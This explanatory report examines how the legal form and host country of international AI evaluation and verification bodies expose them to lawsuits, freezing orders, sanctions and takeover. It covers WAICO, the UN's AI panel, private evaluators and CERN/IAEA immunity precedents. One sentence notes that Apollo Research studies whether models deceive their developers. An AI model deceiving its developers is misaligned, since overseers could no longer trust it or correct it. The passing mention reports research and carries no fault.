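# Legal form and home jurisdiction as vulnerabilities for international AI safety institutions

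## What is a legal home, and what can go wrong with one?

International AI safety institutions are organisations that test AI systems, or check promises about them, for more than one country. Some are evaluation bodies, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually with access from the developer. Others would be verification bodies, which check whether states or companies keep an agreement about AI, for example by inspecting data centres. All need a legal home, meaning a law under which they exist and a country where their staff and property are located. This home largely determines who can sue the organisation, freeze its money, forbid others to deal with it or take it over.

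These bodies hold things that other people want. An evaluator may have access to a developer's unreleased model, along with test results that the developer treats as trade secrets, some of which could help a criminal. It employs people of several nationalities who have to travel, rents computing power from a cloud company and pays its bills from a bank account. A verifier would also keep inspection records that a government might regard as military secrets.

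Proposals for AI institutions often start with what the institution would do and leave its legal form for later. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers forty-nine of them and sorts them by function, such as building scientific consensus or enforcing restrictions. It lists whether to found such a body formally or start with an informal club among the open questions.

### Four legal forms

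The forms differ first in legal personality, the capacity to own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. Treaty organisations, foundations, associations and companies have it, but intergovernmental networks usually do not.

| Form | Who creates it | Who controls it | Which law governs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | States, by an agreement between them | The member states, through a governing body | The founding treaty and international law |
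| Foundation or association | Founders or members, who may be people, companies or governments | A board in a foundation, the members' meeting in an association | The civil law of the country where the founders set it up |
| Company | Incorporators, who file papers with a public registry | Directors, whom shareholders or members usually choose | The company law of the place of incorporation |
| Intergovernmental network | Government offices that agree to work together | Each office's own government | No law of its own; each office stays under its national law |

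The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, uses the term "international organisation" for organisations founded by a treaty or another instrument under international law. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) point out in *Back to Basics* that two states are enough to set one up. The organisation normally also signs a headquarters agreement, a treaty with its host state (the country where it has its headquarters) that sets out its privileges there.

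A foundation is property dedicated to a purpose, with no owners, while an association is a group of members. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began in 2002 as a Swiss foundation. It has since obtained immunities under the national laws of several states and observer status at the UN General Assembly, so a body set up in one legal form can later gain features of another. The company form includes non-profit corporations without shareholders, such as ICANN, the Californian corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names.

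Networks are the loosest of the four. Daugirdas and Linos, following the political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter, define them as regular, purposeful relations between similar government offices in different countries. A network in this pure form has no treaty, secretariat or immunities. It cannot rent a server, so one of the participating offices has to do so. Governments still like the informality. Manulak and Snidal report in *The Supply of Informal International Governance* that the number of informal intergovernmental organisations, a broader group that includes clubs of heads of government, has grown from 27 to over 140 since 1990, while the number of formal ones has grown from 320 to 340.

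### What "jurisdiction" can mean

In this field, an organisation's "home jurisdiction" covers both the country whose law creates it and the country where it has its seat, and these can differ. A volunteer group that studied jurisdiction for ICANN found the word so confusing that it split the concept into seven "layers", published in ICANN's *CCWG-Accountability WS2 Jurisdiction Subgroup Recommendations* (2018). Two layers, dealings with national governments over domestic issues and conditions set by a US government agency, arose from ICANN's own situation. The other five apply to almost any organisation.

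An evaluator might incorporate in Delaware, have its headquarters in Geneva and run a laboratory in London. Delaware law would govern who appoints its directors and how it dissolves. Switzerland would control work permits for the Geneva staff, and Swiss police could search its offices there. English courts would have jurisdiction over the laboratory and its contents. The evaluator's cloud contract could require disputes to be arbitrated in Singapore under New York law. Some contracts omit one of these choices. ICANN's standard registry agreement, for example, sent disputes to arbitration in Los Angeles but named no governing law.

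The list of layers omits the location of banks, servers and suppliers, which often matters more than the seat. For example, the U.S. Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Justice summarize American export control as "the law follows the goods" in their *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024). A product made abroad usually falls under US rules if controlled American components or software make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few destinations. Other rules cover certain foreign-made chips because they were produced with American equipment. A verification body that carried monitoring devices from Geneva to a data centre in a third country might therefore need a US licence, even if nothing in the shipment had ever been in the United States.

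### Courts and freezing orders

A hypothetical case shows what a court can do. An evaluation body, set up as a foundation, publishes a finding that a developer's new model helps beginners write malware. Two of the developer's large customers cancel their contracts. The developer believes the tests were faulty and sues the foundation in its host state for €40 million.

Just defending the suit takes money and time. The court can also order the foundation to disclose relevant documents, possibly including test records that other developers supplied in confidence. And it can grant an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, such as taking the report off the website until the trial.

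The developer may worry that the foundation will have no money left by then, and ask for a freezing order, a court order that stops a party from using its money or property while a claim is decided. English law has worked out the details closely. According to 2TG's *Practical Guide to Freezing Orders* (2023), written by a group of London barristers, the applicant must show

- a good arguable case, which can be one with less than an even chance of success;
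- assets against which the court could enforce a judgment;
- a real risk that the respondent will dissipate those assets;
- that the order is "just and convenient".

Applicants almost always go to the judge without telling the other side, so the foundation could learn of the order when a payment fails.

The order's terms are fairly mild. It covers assets worth roughly the claim plus interest and costs, and the standard form lets the respondent keep paying lawyers and ordinary business expenses. The bank is more likely to cause trouble, because a bank with notice of the order can itself be in contempt of court, as the Australian jurist Biscoe explains. In the English case *Crystalmews Ltd v Metterick & Ors*, the order carried a warning that anyone who knowingly helped to break it could face prison, fines or seizure of assets. A bank clerk who cannot tell whether a cloud computing bill is an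 "ordinary" expense therefore has good reason to withhold the payment.

A freezing order binds a person. 2TG stress that it gives the applicant no right in the money itself and no priority over other creditors, so if the foundation went bankrupt, the developer would have to claim alongside them. In a seizure, a court officer takes control of a particular asset, such as an account or a rack of servers, whatever the owner promises about its future conduct. Seizure generally works only where the asset is, whereas a judge can forbid a person to touch assets anywhere in the world. Banks abroad are a weak point in such a worldwide order, because the law firm Mills & Reeve advises in *I've just been notified of an English freezing order* that an outsider is generally bound only if the English court has jurisdiction over it.

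A court may be able to freeze a body's assets even when the claim is against someone else. In *Convoy Collateral Ltd v Broad Idea* (2021), a claimant wanted to freeze the assets of a company in the British Virgin Islands to support a lawsuit in Hong Kong against one of its directors. The case went to the JCPC, a court in London that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories. A bare majority thought that the claimant did not need a claim against the company itself, provided that it could enforce against the company any judgment it eventually won. Those remarks were not needed for the decision, but 2TG report that the English Court of Appeal has since adopted them.

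### Sanctions

A government can impose blocking sanctions without a lawsuit or any claim against the target. The sanctions freeze the target's property within that government's reach and forbid the country's own nationals and companies to deal with the target. US sanctions matter most because so many payments run through US banks. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them, and the United States has imposed them on judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court.

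According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), US sanctions bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone inside the United States, and companies incorporated there together with their foreign branches. A bank that holds blocked money puts it in a separate interest-bearing account in the United States. The target still owns the money but cannot withdraw it. If an evaluator in Geneva were sanctioned, its American employees would also need permission to keep working for it. So would an American cloud provider and any American developer that wanted to keep giving it access to models.

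A bank in Zurich or Riga is not a US person, but it will usually comply with US sanctions. Its dollar payments typically pass through a correspondent account, which it holds at an American bank. If a payment involves a sanctioned party, the American bank has broken the rules and the foreign bank has "caused" the violation, which is itself an offence. Swedbank Latvia agreed to pay $3,430,900 in 2023 because a customer in Crimea, a sanctioned territory, had used its online banking to send money through American correspondent banks. OFAC can impose civil penalties without proof that anyone knew about the breach. It can also cut a foreign bank off from its correspondent accounts, or put the bank on the sanctions list for giving a target "material support". A bank has little reason to take these risks for the fees from one small non-profit customer.

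OFAC can soften the effect of sanctions by issuing licences. A specific licence permits named parties to carry out a particular transaction, and a general licence permits a class of transactions for anyone who meets its conditions. Foreign firms can usually rely on the same permissions without risking sanctions themselves. Companies are also exposed through their owners, because any entity is blocked if blocked persons own half or more of it, even if its name is on no list. An evaluator with a dominant shareholder could therefore be blocked for something the shareholder did.

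### Takeover

Takeover here means any change of control that goes against the body's purpose. The obvious case is a buyer acquiring a company's shares. A court can bring about the same result through receivership, in which a court-appointed person runs the organisation in place of its directors. A receiver at an evaluation body would probably take over its passwords as well as its debts, and would answer to the court rather than to the people who founded the body to make AI safer. Courts in Mauritius froze the accounts of AFRINIC, Africa's registry of internet addresses, and later put it in receivership.

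Nobody can buy a treaty organisation, but its host state controls the visas, and a powerful member can withhold its contribution or press for its own candidate as director. The organisation's staff are some defence against these pressures. David Lewis was executive secretary of the Financial Action Task Force, an anti-money-laundering network that had acquired its own secretariat, until he resigned in 2021. Daugirdas and Linos quote him as saying that a "strong, independent, impartial secretariat" was the network's best protection against domination by individual states.

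### Immunity

In the example of the developer and its €40 million, suppose now that the evaluator is a treaty organisation and that its host state has granted it the protections that the 1946 *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations* gives the UN.

The first is immunity from suit, which protects an organisation from being brought before a national court. The judge dismisses the claim without considering whether the tests were sound. An organisation can waive this immunity, and a cautious developer might insist on a waiver before sharing a model. If the organisation has waived immunity, the judge hears the case and may award the full €40 million.

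The developer still cannot collect by force, because a separate immunity from execution protects the organisation's property from seizure to satisfy a judgment or claim. Under the 1946 convention, a waiver of immunity never extends to execution. The developer would have to persuade the organisation or its member states to pay.

Inviolability means that national authorities may not enter the premises or search the archives without consent. A court officer cannot walk in and copy the test records, for example, and the convention protects the archives "wherever located". Under separate clauses, officials are exempt from immigration restrictions and cannot face legal proceedings for what they say or do in their official capacity. Experts on mission are immune from arrest, which would matter a great deal to an inspector at a data centre. These protections bind only states that have agreed to them,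 so a server in any other country may have no protection.

If the evaluator were a network, the developer could not sue it, because it would not be a legal person. The developer would instead sue the national office that published the report, and the law of that office's country would determine whether the claim could proceed.

The developer in this story may be right about the tests, and immunity can leave it with no court to hear its case. Oyarzábal raised this objection with his colleagues on the International Law Commission in *Statement by Mr. Mario Oyarzábal* (2026). He noted that international organisations can bring claims in national courts that may not hear claims against them, and that arbitration is often too expensive for the other side. He wanted to keep the immunity but also to state that private parties have a right of access to justice. The Commission adopted draft guidelines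 on such disputes on 29 May 2026, but only on first reading, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026).

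## Which AI safety bodies exist or are proposed, and what legal form do they have?

As of late 2026, one intergovernmental AI body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, has its own founding treaty. It may not legally exist yet, because the treaty needs three ratifications and only two approvals are publicly known. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, several governments' AI institutes cooperate through a network, and the best-known outside evaluators are private organisations in the United States and Britain. None of these can inspect a data centre against a government's wishes, and bodies with that power have only been proposed.

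### WAICO's members and treaty

Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement establishes an "independent intergovernmental international organization" headquartered in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the signatories.

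Eight more states signed two weeks later, bringing the total to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Dominica on 30 July and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July. By mid-November the Chinese count was 38 founding members, according to Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026). The last one is probably Kyrgyzstan. Azattyk's *Кыргызстан жасалма интеллект боюнча дүйнөлүк уюмду негиздөөчүлөрдүн катарына кирди* reports that the country's head of cabinet announced at a trade fair in Hangzhou that it had joined the founders.

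Signing the WAICO agreement does not make a state a member. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications (Article 15), according to the international lawyer Magliveras, who has analysed it article by article. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) reports that Russia's government published its acceptance on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. A third state may have approved the agreement without press coverage, so WAICO could already be in force or could still need one more ratification.

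China seems to be WAICO's initiator, host state and depositary (the keeper of the treaty's official record of who has joined and when). The notification clause suggests the last of these roles, because the government that receives such notices is normally the depositary.

### Does WAICO have immunity?

People outside the member governments cannot easily tell whether the World AI Cooperation Organization's treaty gives it legal personality, privileges or immunities, because the full text is hard to find in English, Chinese or Russian. Magliveras covers the organization's organs, voting, budget, membership and withdrawal, but does not mention any of the three. The state news agency's list of the treaty's contents, in 孙 and 周 (2026), *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, runs from purposes and principles to decision procedures and membership. It does not mention immunities either, but it ends with the Chinese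 for "and so on", and the treaty may well contain a clause on them.

If it does not, legal personality is the smaller problem, because courts can infer it from the tasks that states give an organisation, as the International Court of Justice did for the United Nations in 1949. Immunities are harder to infer, and WAICO would need them from another source. A headquarters agreement would bind only China, so the protection of a server in São Paulo or an office in Nairobi would depend on the treaty or on local law.

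An AI developer would want to see the immunity clause and the headquarters agreement before handing over an unreleased model. Without them, it could not know whether Chinese police may search the laboratory or whether a competitor could get the model's test records through a court.

### Who decides in WAICO

The treaty creates two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council takes the decisions and can set up subsidiary bodies. It elects its chairperson at an annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras notes that the treaty does not define the chairperson's powers.

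Under Article 7, at least two-thirds of all members must attend. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting. The thresholds below assume that every member present votes.

| Members of WAICO | Must attend | Votes needed at minimum attendance | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
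| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras calculates slightly different figures. By his count, 13 votes could carry a decision among 29 members, and a single vote could carry one among three, which he says would defeat the purpose of an international organisation. But two-thirds of 20 is 13⅓, so the proposal needs 14 votes when 20 members are present, and both votes when two are present.

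His figures hold if one member abstains. Many international bodies do not count an abstaining member as "voting", and with 19 votes cast, 13 are enough. If two of three members are present and one of them abstains, one vote would be enough. The Council will presumably settle how to count abstentions in its rules of procedure.

His broader worry about a tiny membership is reasonable. The treaty leaves the Council to write the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions, and the Council can start work with three members. China and one ally could adopt all of these before the other 35 signatories finish ratifying. The other two members could also outvote China, since Magliveras reports no veto and no weighted votes. Later members could reopen the rules only by consensus or a two-thirds vote.

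A state can leave WAICO by giving at least a year's written notice, but it must still meet the obligations it took on as a member, including any unpaid contributions. A year's notice would be useful for a verification body, because inspectors could keep working while the other members decided how to respond. WAICO has no inspectors, so the remaining members would mostly lose the departing state's contribution to the budget.

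### Who pays

Under Article 9, members pay annual contributions to WAICO, and the Council may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. WAICO can also earn "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean paid services, perhaps even for non-members.

The Council sets annual contributions on a scale that follows the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. There are ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay. Magliveras finds the choice of model puzzling, and the treaty does not explain it.

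The Council must approve any outside gift, and the gift must not "prejudice, restrict, distort, or alter" WAICO's purposes or functions. This rule is sensible for a body that runs training courses but would be too weak for one that evaluates AI models, because a developer could pay a large part of its evaluator's budget as long as two-thirds of the Council saw no distortion.

If Iran, a signatory, ratifies and pays its WAICO contribution in dollars, the payment will probably need an OFAC licence, and WAICO's bank will have a reason to scrutinise the rest of the account.

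### The case for WAICO and the case against it

China's argument is mostly about who gets to take part. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. Economic Daily argues that AI governance lags behind the technology, is badly fragmented, and gives developing countries far too little say. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, made a similar point at the conference the next day, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies." Kazakhstan's president said that WAICO could become a leading institution in the field.

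WAICO's planned work fits this argument. 孙 and 周 report that its first priority is help with AI skills and access, through training, joint research and technical cooperation. Its next priorities are matching countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them, encouraging open-source development, and supporting the UN's role. They also report an assurance that membership will not put "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. That will reassure governments that want cheap models and training, but it also suggests that WAICO is not meant to stop anyone from building something dangerous.

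WAICO's critics are less organised, and some of the supposed criticism of it is about something else. TNW, citing Reuters, reports that the United States argued at a UN meeting in July that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, but WAICO regulates nobody, so the argument hardly applies to it. Analysts in the same report describe WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks, and an Asian diplomat says China "portrays itself as speaking up for" countries left behind in the AI race. These remarks are about China's motives and leave open whether WAICO will be useful to its members.

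Magliveras has the more substantial objection. He calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state", and cites a suggestion from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that China will use it to influence discussions at the UN. But he also thinks the UN has left a gap by failing to regulate AI, and he is not surprised that newcomers try to fill it.

He also expects Western states to stay away, partly because the European Union already has its AI Act. That reason is less convincing, since China has its own rules for generative AI and still founded WAICO. WAICO's seat and membership list seem likelier to make Western governments hesitate.

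WAICO's purposes include jointly addressing AI risks, and its functions include aligning technical standards, but it is not currently an evaluation or verification body. The Council could create a testing laboratory as a subsidiary body by a two-thirds vote, though the treaty as Magliveras describes it gives that laboratory no right to demand a model from anyone. Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI, which would keep inspectors out of a military data centre.

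### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a UN expert body with forty members who serve in a personal capacity. It has no founding treaty. The General Assembly decided to establish it in the Pact for the Future in September 2024 and set its terms of reference in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025 (UN General Assembly, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, 2025). The same resolution covers the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments that first met in July 2026.

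The panel is therefore not a legal person separate from the UN, which signs its contracts and holds its money. A developer that wanted to sue over one of the panel's reports would have to sue the UN, which has legal immunity. The panel's members can probably claim the protections that the 1946 convention gives to experts on mission.

This arrangement is attractive because it gives a new body immunities in most of the world from its first day, and no parliament has to ratify anything. But the body then depends on the UN's finances and on the General Assembly, which can rewrite its terms of reference with another resolution.

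It also gives the panel no power over anyone. Magliveras points out that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. A panel that reads published research can do its work without such power. An evaluation body set up the same way would be well protected from lawsuits but would still have to ask each developer for access.

### Private evaluators

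The organisations that test unreleased models have much more ordinary legal forms. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, is a tax-exempt non-profit in Berkeley, California. It split from the Alignment Research Center, another Californian non-profit, in 2023. AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) is also an American non-profit. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded it to develop standards for outside audits of AI companies. It does not aim to carry out most of those audits itself.

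Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is based in London. It started in 2023 as a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, an American charity. Many young research groups begin this way because it saves them from having to found an organisation. The sponsor receives the donations and signs the contracts. The project has no legal personality, so a claimant would sue the sponsor, and a lawsuit over an unrelated project could tie up the research group's money.

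None of these organisations has legal immunity, and METR also has to follow US sanctions. If OFAC put a foreign AI developer on its blocking list, METR would need a licence to test that developer's models, even if both sides wanted the test and the results would improve safety.

This has been tolerable so far because private evaluators mostly work for, or with, developers in the same few countries. It would be less tolerable for an organisation that had to report on both American and Chinese models and be trusted in both countries.

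### Proposals for stronger bodies

People who propose new AI institutions often compare them to existing ones. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most capable AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA, the UN-linked agency that inspects nuclear facilities. The new body would inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The comparison implies a treaty organisation, but the post does not say who would sign the treaty or where the agency would be based.

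*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. The paper discusses at length whether each would work politically. It covers legal form in much less detail, though the partnership would include companies as well as governments.

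Two later proposals are closer to arms control, and they make opposite choices about legal form. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement in 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips to verify compliance. A suitable headquarters for the inspectors would be hard to find. If they were based in Washington or Beijing, the host government could use a search warrant to obtain the other country's inspection records, unless the archives were legally inviolable and the host respected that.

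In the same year, Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty that would need no new headquarters. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of developers above a threshold of computing power and could order a pause. Each institute would stay under its own government, so the network would not be exposed to a single host state, but every pause order would have to be valid under some country's national law.

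A "CERN for AI" would be a shared laboratory, like the particle physics centre near Geneva. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published one blueprint for it in 2025. CERN is a treaty organisation, but a European AI laboratory could instead be a joint undertaking, a research body that the European Union (EU) creates by regulation. It would then exist under EU law, and a non-EU country that helped fund it would be joining a body that the EU had created.

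The most developed argument about legal form is *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) by Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University. Huang's version of WAICO would write binding safety standards and monitor whether members followed them, which would make it far stronger than the WAICO that 29 states had signed up to a week earlier.

Huang compares four kinds of organisation and takes something from each.

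- The IAEA shows that states will accept inspections under a treaty, although its statute took years to negotiate and its members often deadlock. Huang would therefore begin with a general framework treaty and add stricter protocols as states come to agree on them.
- Technical bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization get wide compliance by making states announce where they depart from a standard. They cannot compel anyone, so Huang would put their expert committees inside a binding treaty.
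- Campaign groups and industry partnerships have influence without authority. They would get an advisory council, in which affected communities, developers and governments each had an equal voice.
- Joint projects such as CERN and the International Space Station show how to share expensive equipment. A "Frontier Model Evaluation Facility" would follow this pattern, with its own protocol and voting rules.

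The space station is the most relevant example for jurisdiction. Each partner keeps jurisdiction over the parts it supplied, and the partners have promised not to bring claims against each other for damage. Huang mentions this as a neat way to settle a conflict between legal systems but does not apply it further to AI. An AI evaluation facility could use a similar arrangement, with laboratories in three countries, each under its own country's law, and a promise by the members not to sue over test results. A hostile government could then close only the laboratory in its own country. The promise would also have to cover developers, since they are much more likely to sue than governments are.

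Huang, Ho and colleagues, and the OpenAI post all propose new international organisations with considerable power over AI developers. None of them specifies where the organisation should have its seat, what immunities it would need, or what would happen if the host state turned against it.

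## Does a treaty keep a body out of its host country's courts?

A treaty usually keeps a body out of its host country's courts, but the founding treaty is seldom enough by itself. It normally provides for immunities in general terms, a headquarters agreement with the host state spells them out, and national law requires local judges to apply them. A gap in any of the three can leave the organisation open to lawsuits. In the United States, immunity under national law depends largely on the President.

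### How CERN got its immunity

CERN came into legal existence on 29 September 1954. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1971), the amended text of its 1953 founding treaty, gives it legal personality in its member states, but Article IX leaves immunities to agreements that CERN would conclude later. The agreement with Switzerland, signed in June 1955, took effect retroactively from 3 May. An AI evaluator in the same position would be wise to refuse unreleased models until its headquarters agreement was in force.

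The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne* (1955) makes CERN immune from every form of judicial action unless its Council, where the member states sit, or the Council's delegate waives the immunity. CERN's property is immune from search, confiscation and any other interference by a public authority. No Swiss official may enter the site without the Director-General's express consent, and all documents that CERN owns or possesses are inviolable. In return, CERN must arrange some other satisfactory way of settling private disputes.

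Two clauses leave Switzerland some freedom. Article 26 preserves the government's right to take all useful precautions for Swiss security, though it must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow so that the two can agree on the measures. If talks about revising the agreement fail, either side can end it on two years' notice.

In 1965 CERN's site grew across the border into France, which made its own agreement with the laboratory. *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (Taittinger, 1972) presented a revised version to the French Senate. A separate convention between France and Switzerland leaves CERN's seat in Geneva. CERN also lists three-party agreements on radiation safety, emergencies and the law that applies to contractors who work on both sides of the border.

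CERN has two host countries, France and Switzerland, so neither government can withdraw protection from the whole site. If France ended its agreement, the Swiss agreement would still cover the offices and archives in Geneva. But CERN also needs both governments to cooperate, because an accelerator that crosses the border cannot run with only one half. An AI laboratory could benefit more from having two hosts, since it could keep a full copy of its records in each country, though it would have to guard both copies.

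CERN managed with its two host agreements for about forty years. Its legal counsel, Eva-Maria Gröniger-Voss, explains in the CERN Bulletin's *New Protocol grants CERN privileges and immunities* (2007) that this changed when the laboratory began building the Large Hadron Collider. The collider's 1,232 dipole magnets had parts from more than twenty firms in some ten countries. The parts kept crossing borders where CERN had no customs privileges, and staff on their way to suppliers phoned from border posts where officials had stopped them.

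CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004) extended the protections to the other member states that ratified it. It entered into force in February 2007, after twelve ratifications, but some members took much longer to join. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* shows that Belgium, a founding member of CERN, joined only in July 2014.

The protocol protects CERN from suit only in its official activities, and a court can still hear a case if

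- the Council has waived immunity for it;
- someone claims damages for an accident with a CERN vehicle, or the case concerns a driving offence;
- someone wants to enforce an arbitration award made under the protocol;
- CERN has sued first and the other side brings a directly related counterclaim.

The exceptions for seizure are narrower. They cover a waiver by the Council, temporary measures to investigate or prevent road accidents, and deductions from an employee's salary to pay a debt confirmed by a final court ruling. Like the Swiss agreement, the protocol preserves each state's right to protect its security.

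### The IAEA in Vienna

The IAEA's Statute follows the pattern of CERN's convention. Article XV gives the agency the immunities it needs for its functions and leaves their definition to separate agreements. The agency signed one with Austria in December 1957. On 1 July 1959, its board approved a general text for all members, the *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (IAEA, 1967).

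Austria's agreement with the IAEA recognises the "extraterritoriality" of the agency's headquarters in Vienna, but it also provides that Austrian law applies there, except where the agreement or an agency regulation says otherwise. A theft in the canteen is therefore a crime under Austrian law, although the police need the agency's consent to enter and investigate.

The agreement also keeps the headquarters where it is unless the IAEA decides to move, which is firmer than CERN's two years' notice. The IAEA needed a separate agreement for its laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna. An evaluation body that opened a second testing site would also have to check that its host agreement covered the new address.

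East Germany printed the general agreement in its law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975). The table compares its main clauses with CERN's.

| Protection | CERN in Switzerland (1955) | CERN in other member states (2004) | IAEA general agreement (1959) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit | Immune unless the Council or its delegate waives | Immune for official activities, with four exceptions | Immune unless the agency expressly waives |
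| Execution and search | Immune, with no stated exception | Immune from seizure, with three exceptions | Immune, and a waiver never extends to execution |
| Premises | No entry without the Director-General's consent | The same, but officials may presume consent in a fire or other disaster | Inviolable |
| Archives | Documents that CERN owns or possesses | Documents "in whatever form", wherever they are and whoever holds them | Documents that the agency owns or holds, wherever they are |

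The rules on execution differ between bodies, which matters to anyone who lends one something valuable. Under the 2004 protocol, CERN's Council can agree, in a particular case, to let a creditor collect. The IAEA cannot agree to this, because its general agreement has the same rule as the UN's 1946 convention: "no waiver of immunity shall extend to any measure of execution".

The general agreement also covers inspectors on their way to and from a site. According to the Gesetzblatt der DDR, they are immune from arrest and from seizure of their baggage, and their papers are inviolable. A verification body would need the same clause from every country it inspected and every country its inspectors passed through.

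### The alternative-remedy test

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were British programmers whom private firms had supplied to the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, Germany. When their contracts ended in 1990, they sued the agency in a German labour court, arguing that German law on temporary work had made them its employees. The agency claimed immunity, and the German courts dismissed the case. Waite and Kennedy then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had denied them access to a court.

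In *Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (1999) the court unanimously found no violation. A "material factor" was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights. The court thought they did, because they could have gone to the agency's own appeals board or sued the firms that had hired them out. European judges have since used this test to decide whether an organisation should have immunity.

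The test has limits. In 2013 the same court upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, even though they had no other forum for suing it. The test also binds only parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, which include Switzerland, Austria and the Netherlands but not China or the United States. An evaluator with a sham complaints procedure might therefore lose its immunity in Geneva, but it would not face this test in Shanghai.

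### The frozen escrow account

SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, bought fuel for its operations in Afghanistan from a group of companies called Supreme. Stibbe's *Lifting attachments on assets of international organisations in another state* recounts that in 2015 Supreme sued SHAPE and a NATO command in the Netherlands over unpaid bills. Supreme also obtained a garnishment, an order that froze an escrow account in Belgium before any court had decided who owed what. The account held money the parties had set aside for possible payments under the contracts.

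The NATO treaty that covers SHAPE expressly forbids seizure of its property but has no general clause on immunity from suit. SHAPE therefore had to argue for that immunity from its status as an international organisation, and it lost at first. Kelley Drye's *Dutch Courts Give Judgment on Immunities of NATO Supreme Headquarters* explains that the only alternative forum was a panel of people linked to the two NATO headquarters, and the Dutch court did not think this met the Waite and Kennedy test.

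SHAPE did better on the frozen money. In June 2017 two Dutch courts upheld its immunity from execution, and the appeal court held that setting up the escrow account had not waived that immunity. Belgian courts gave effect to the ruling. Supreme appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. According to the American Society of International Law, the EU court held in 2020 that an organisation's reliance on immunity from execution does not stop a court from examining whether it has jurisdiction.

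SHAPE later won its immunity from suit on appeal too. Conflict of Laws' *The SHAPE v Supreme litigation* notes that, as a result, no independent arbiter had yet examined whether SHAPE owed the money. An AI body that sets money aside for claims should agree from the start who decides them and whether immunity still covers the account.

### Immunity by executive order in the United States

In the United States, immunity depends on the organisation. The 1946 convention protects the UN itself. Most other organisations rely on the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, under which the President designates eligible bodies by executive order. To be eligible, an organisation generally has to be one in which the United States takes part. The US government's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) says the country never ratified the separate convention for the UN's specialised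 agencies, so they need a designation too.

The President can also withhold, withdraw or limit any of the immunities, or revoke a designation because of abuse, without a vote in Congress. When Ronald Reagan designated Interpol, the international police organisation, in 1983, he did not protect its property from search or make its archives inviolable. Barack Obama added both protections in 2009. An evaluator with an American office could therefore be immune from suit but still subject to a search warrant.

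*Jam v International Finance Corporation* decided how much immunity from suit a designation gives. The corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, is based in Washington and lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen sued it in Washington, alleging that the plant had polluted their air, land and water and that the corporation had failed to enforce its own environmental conditions.

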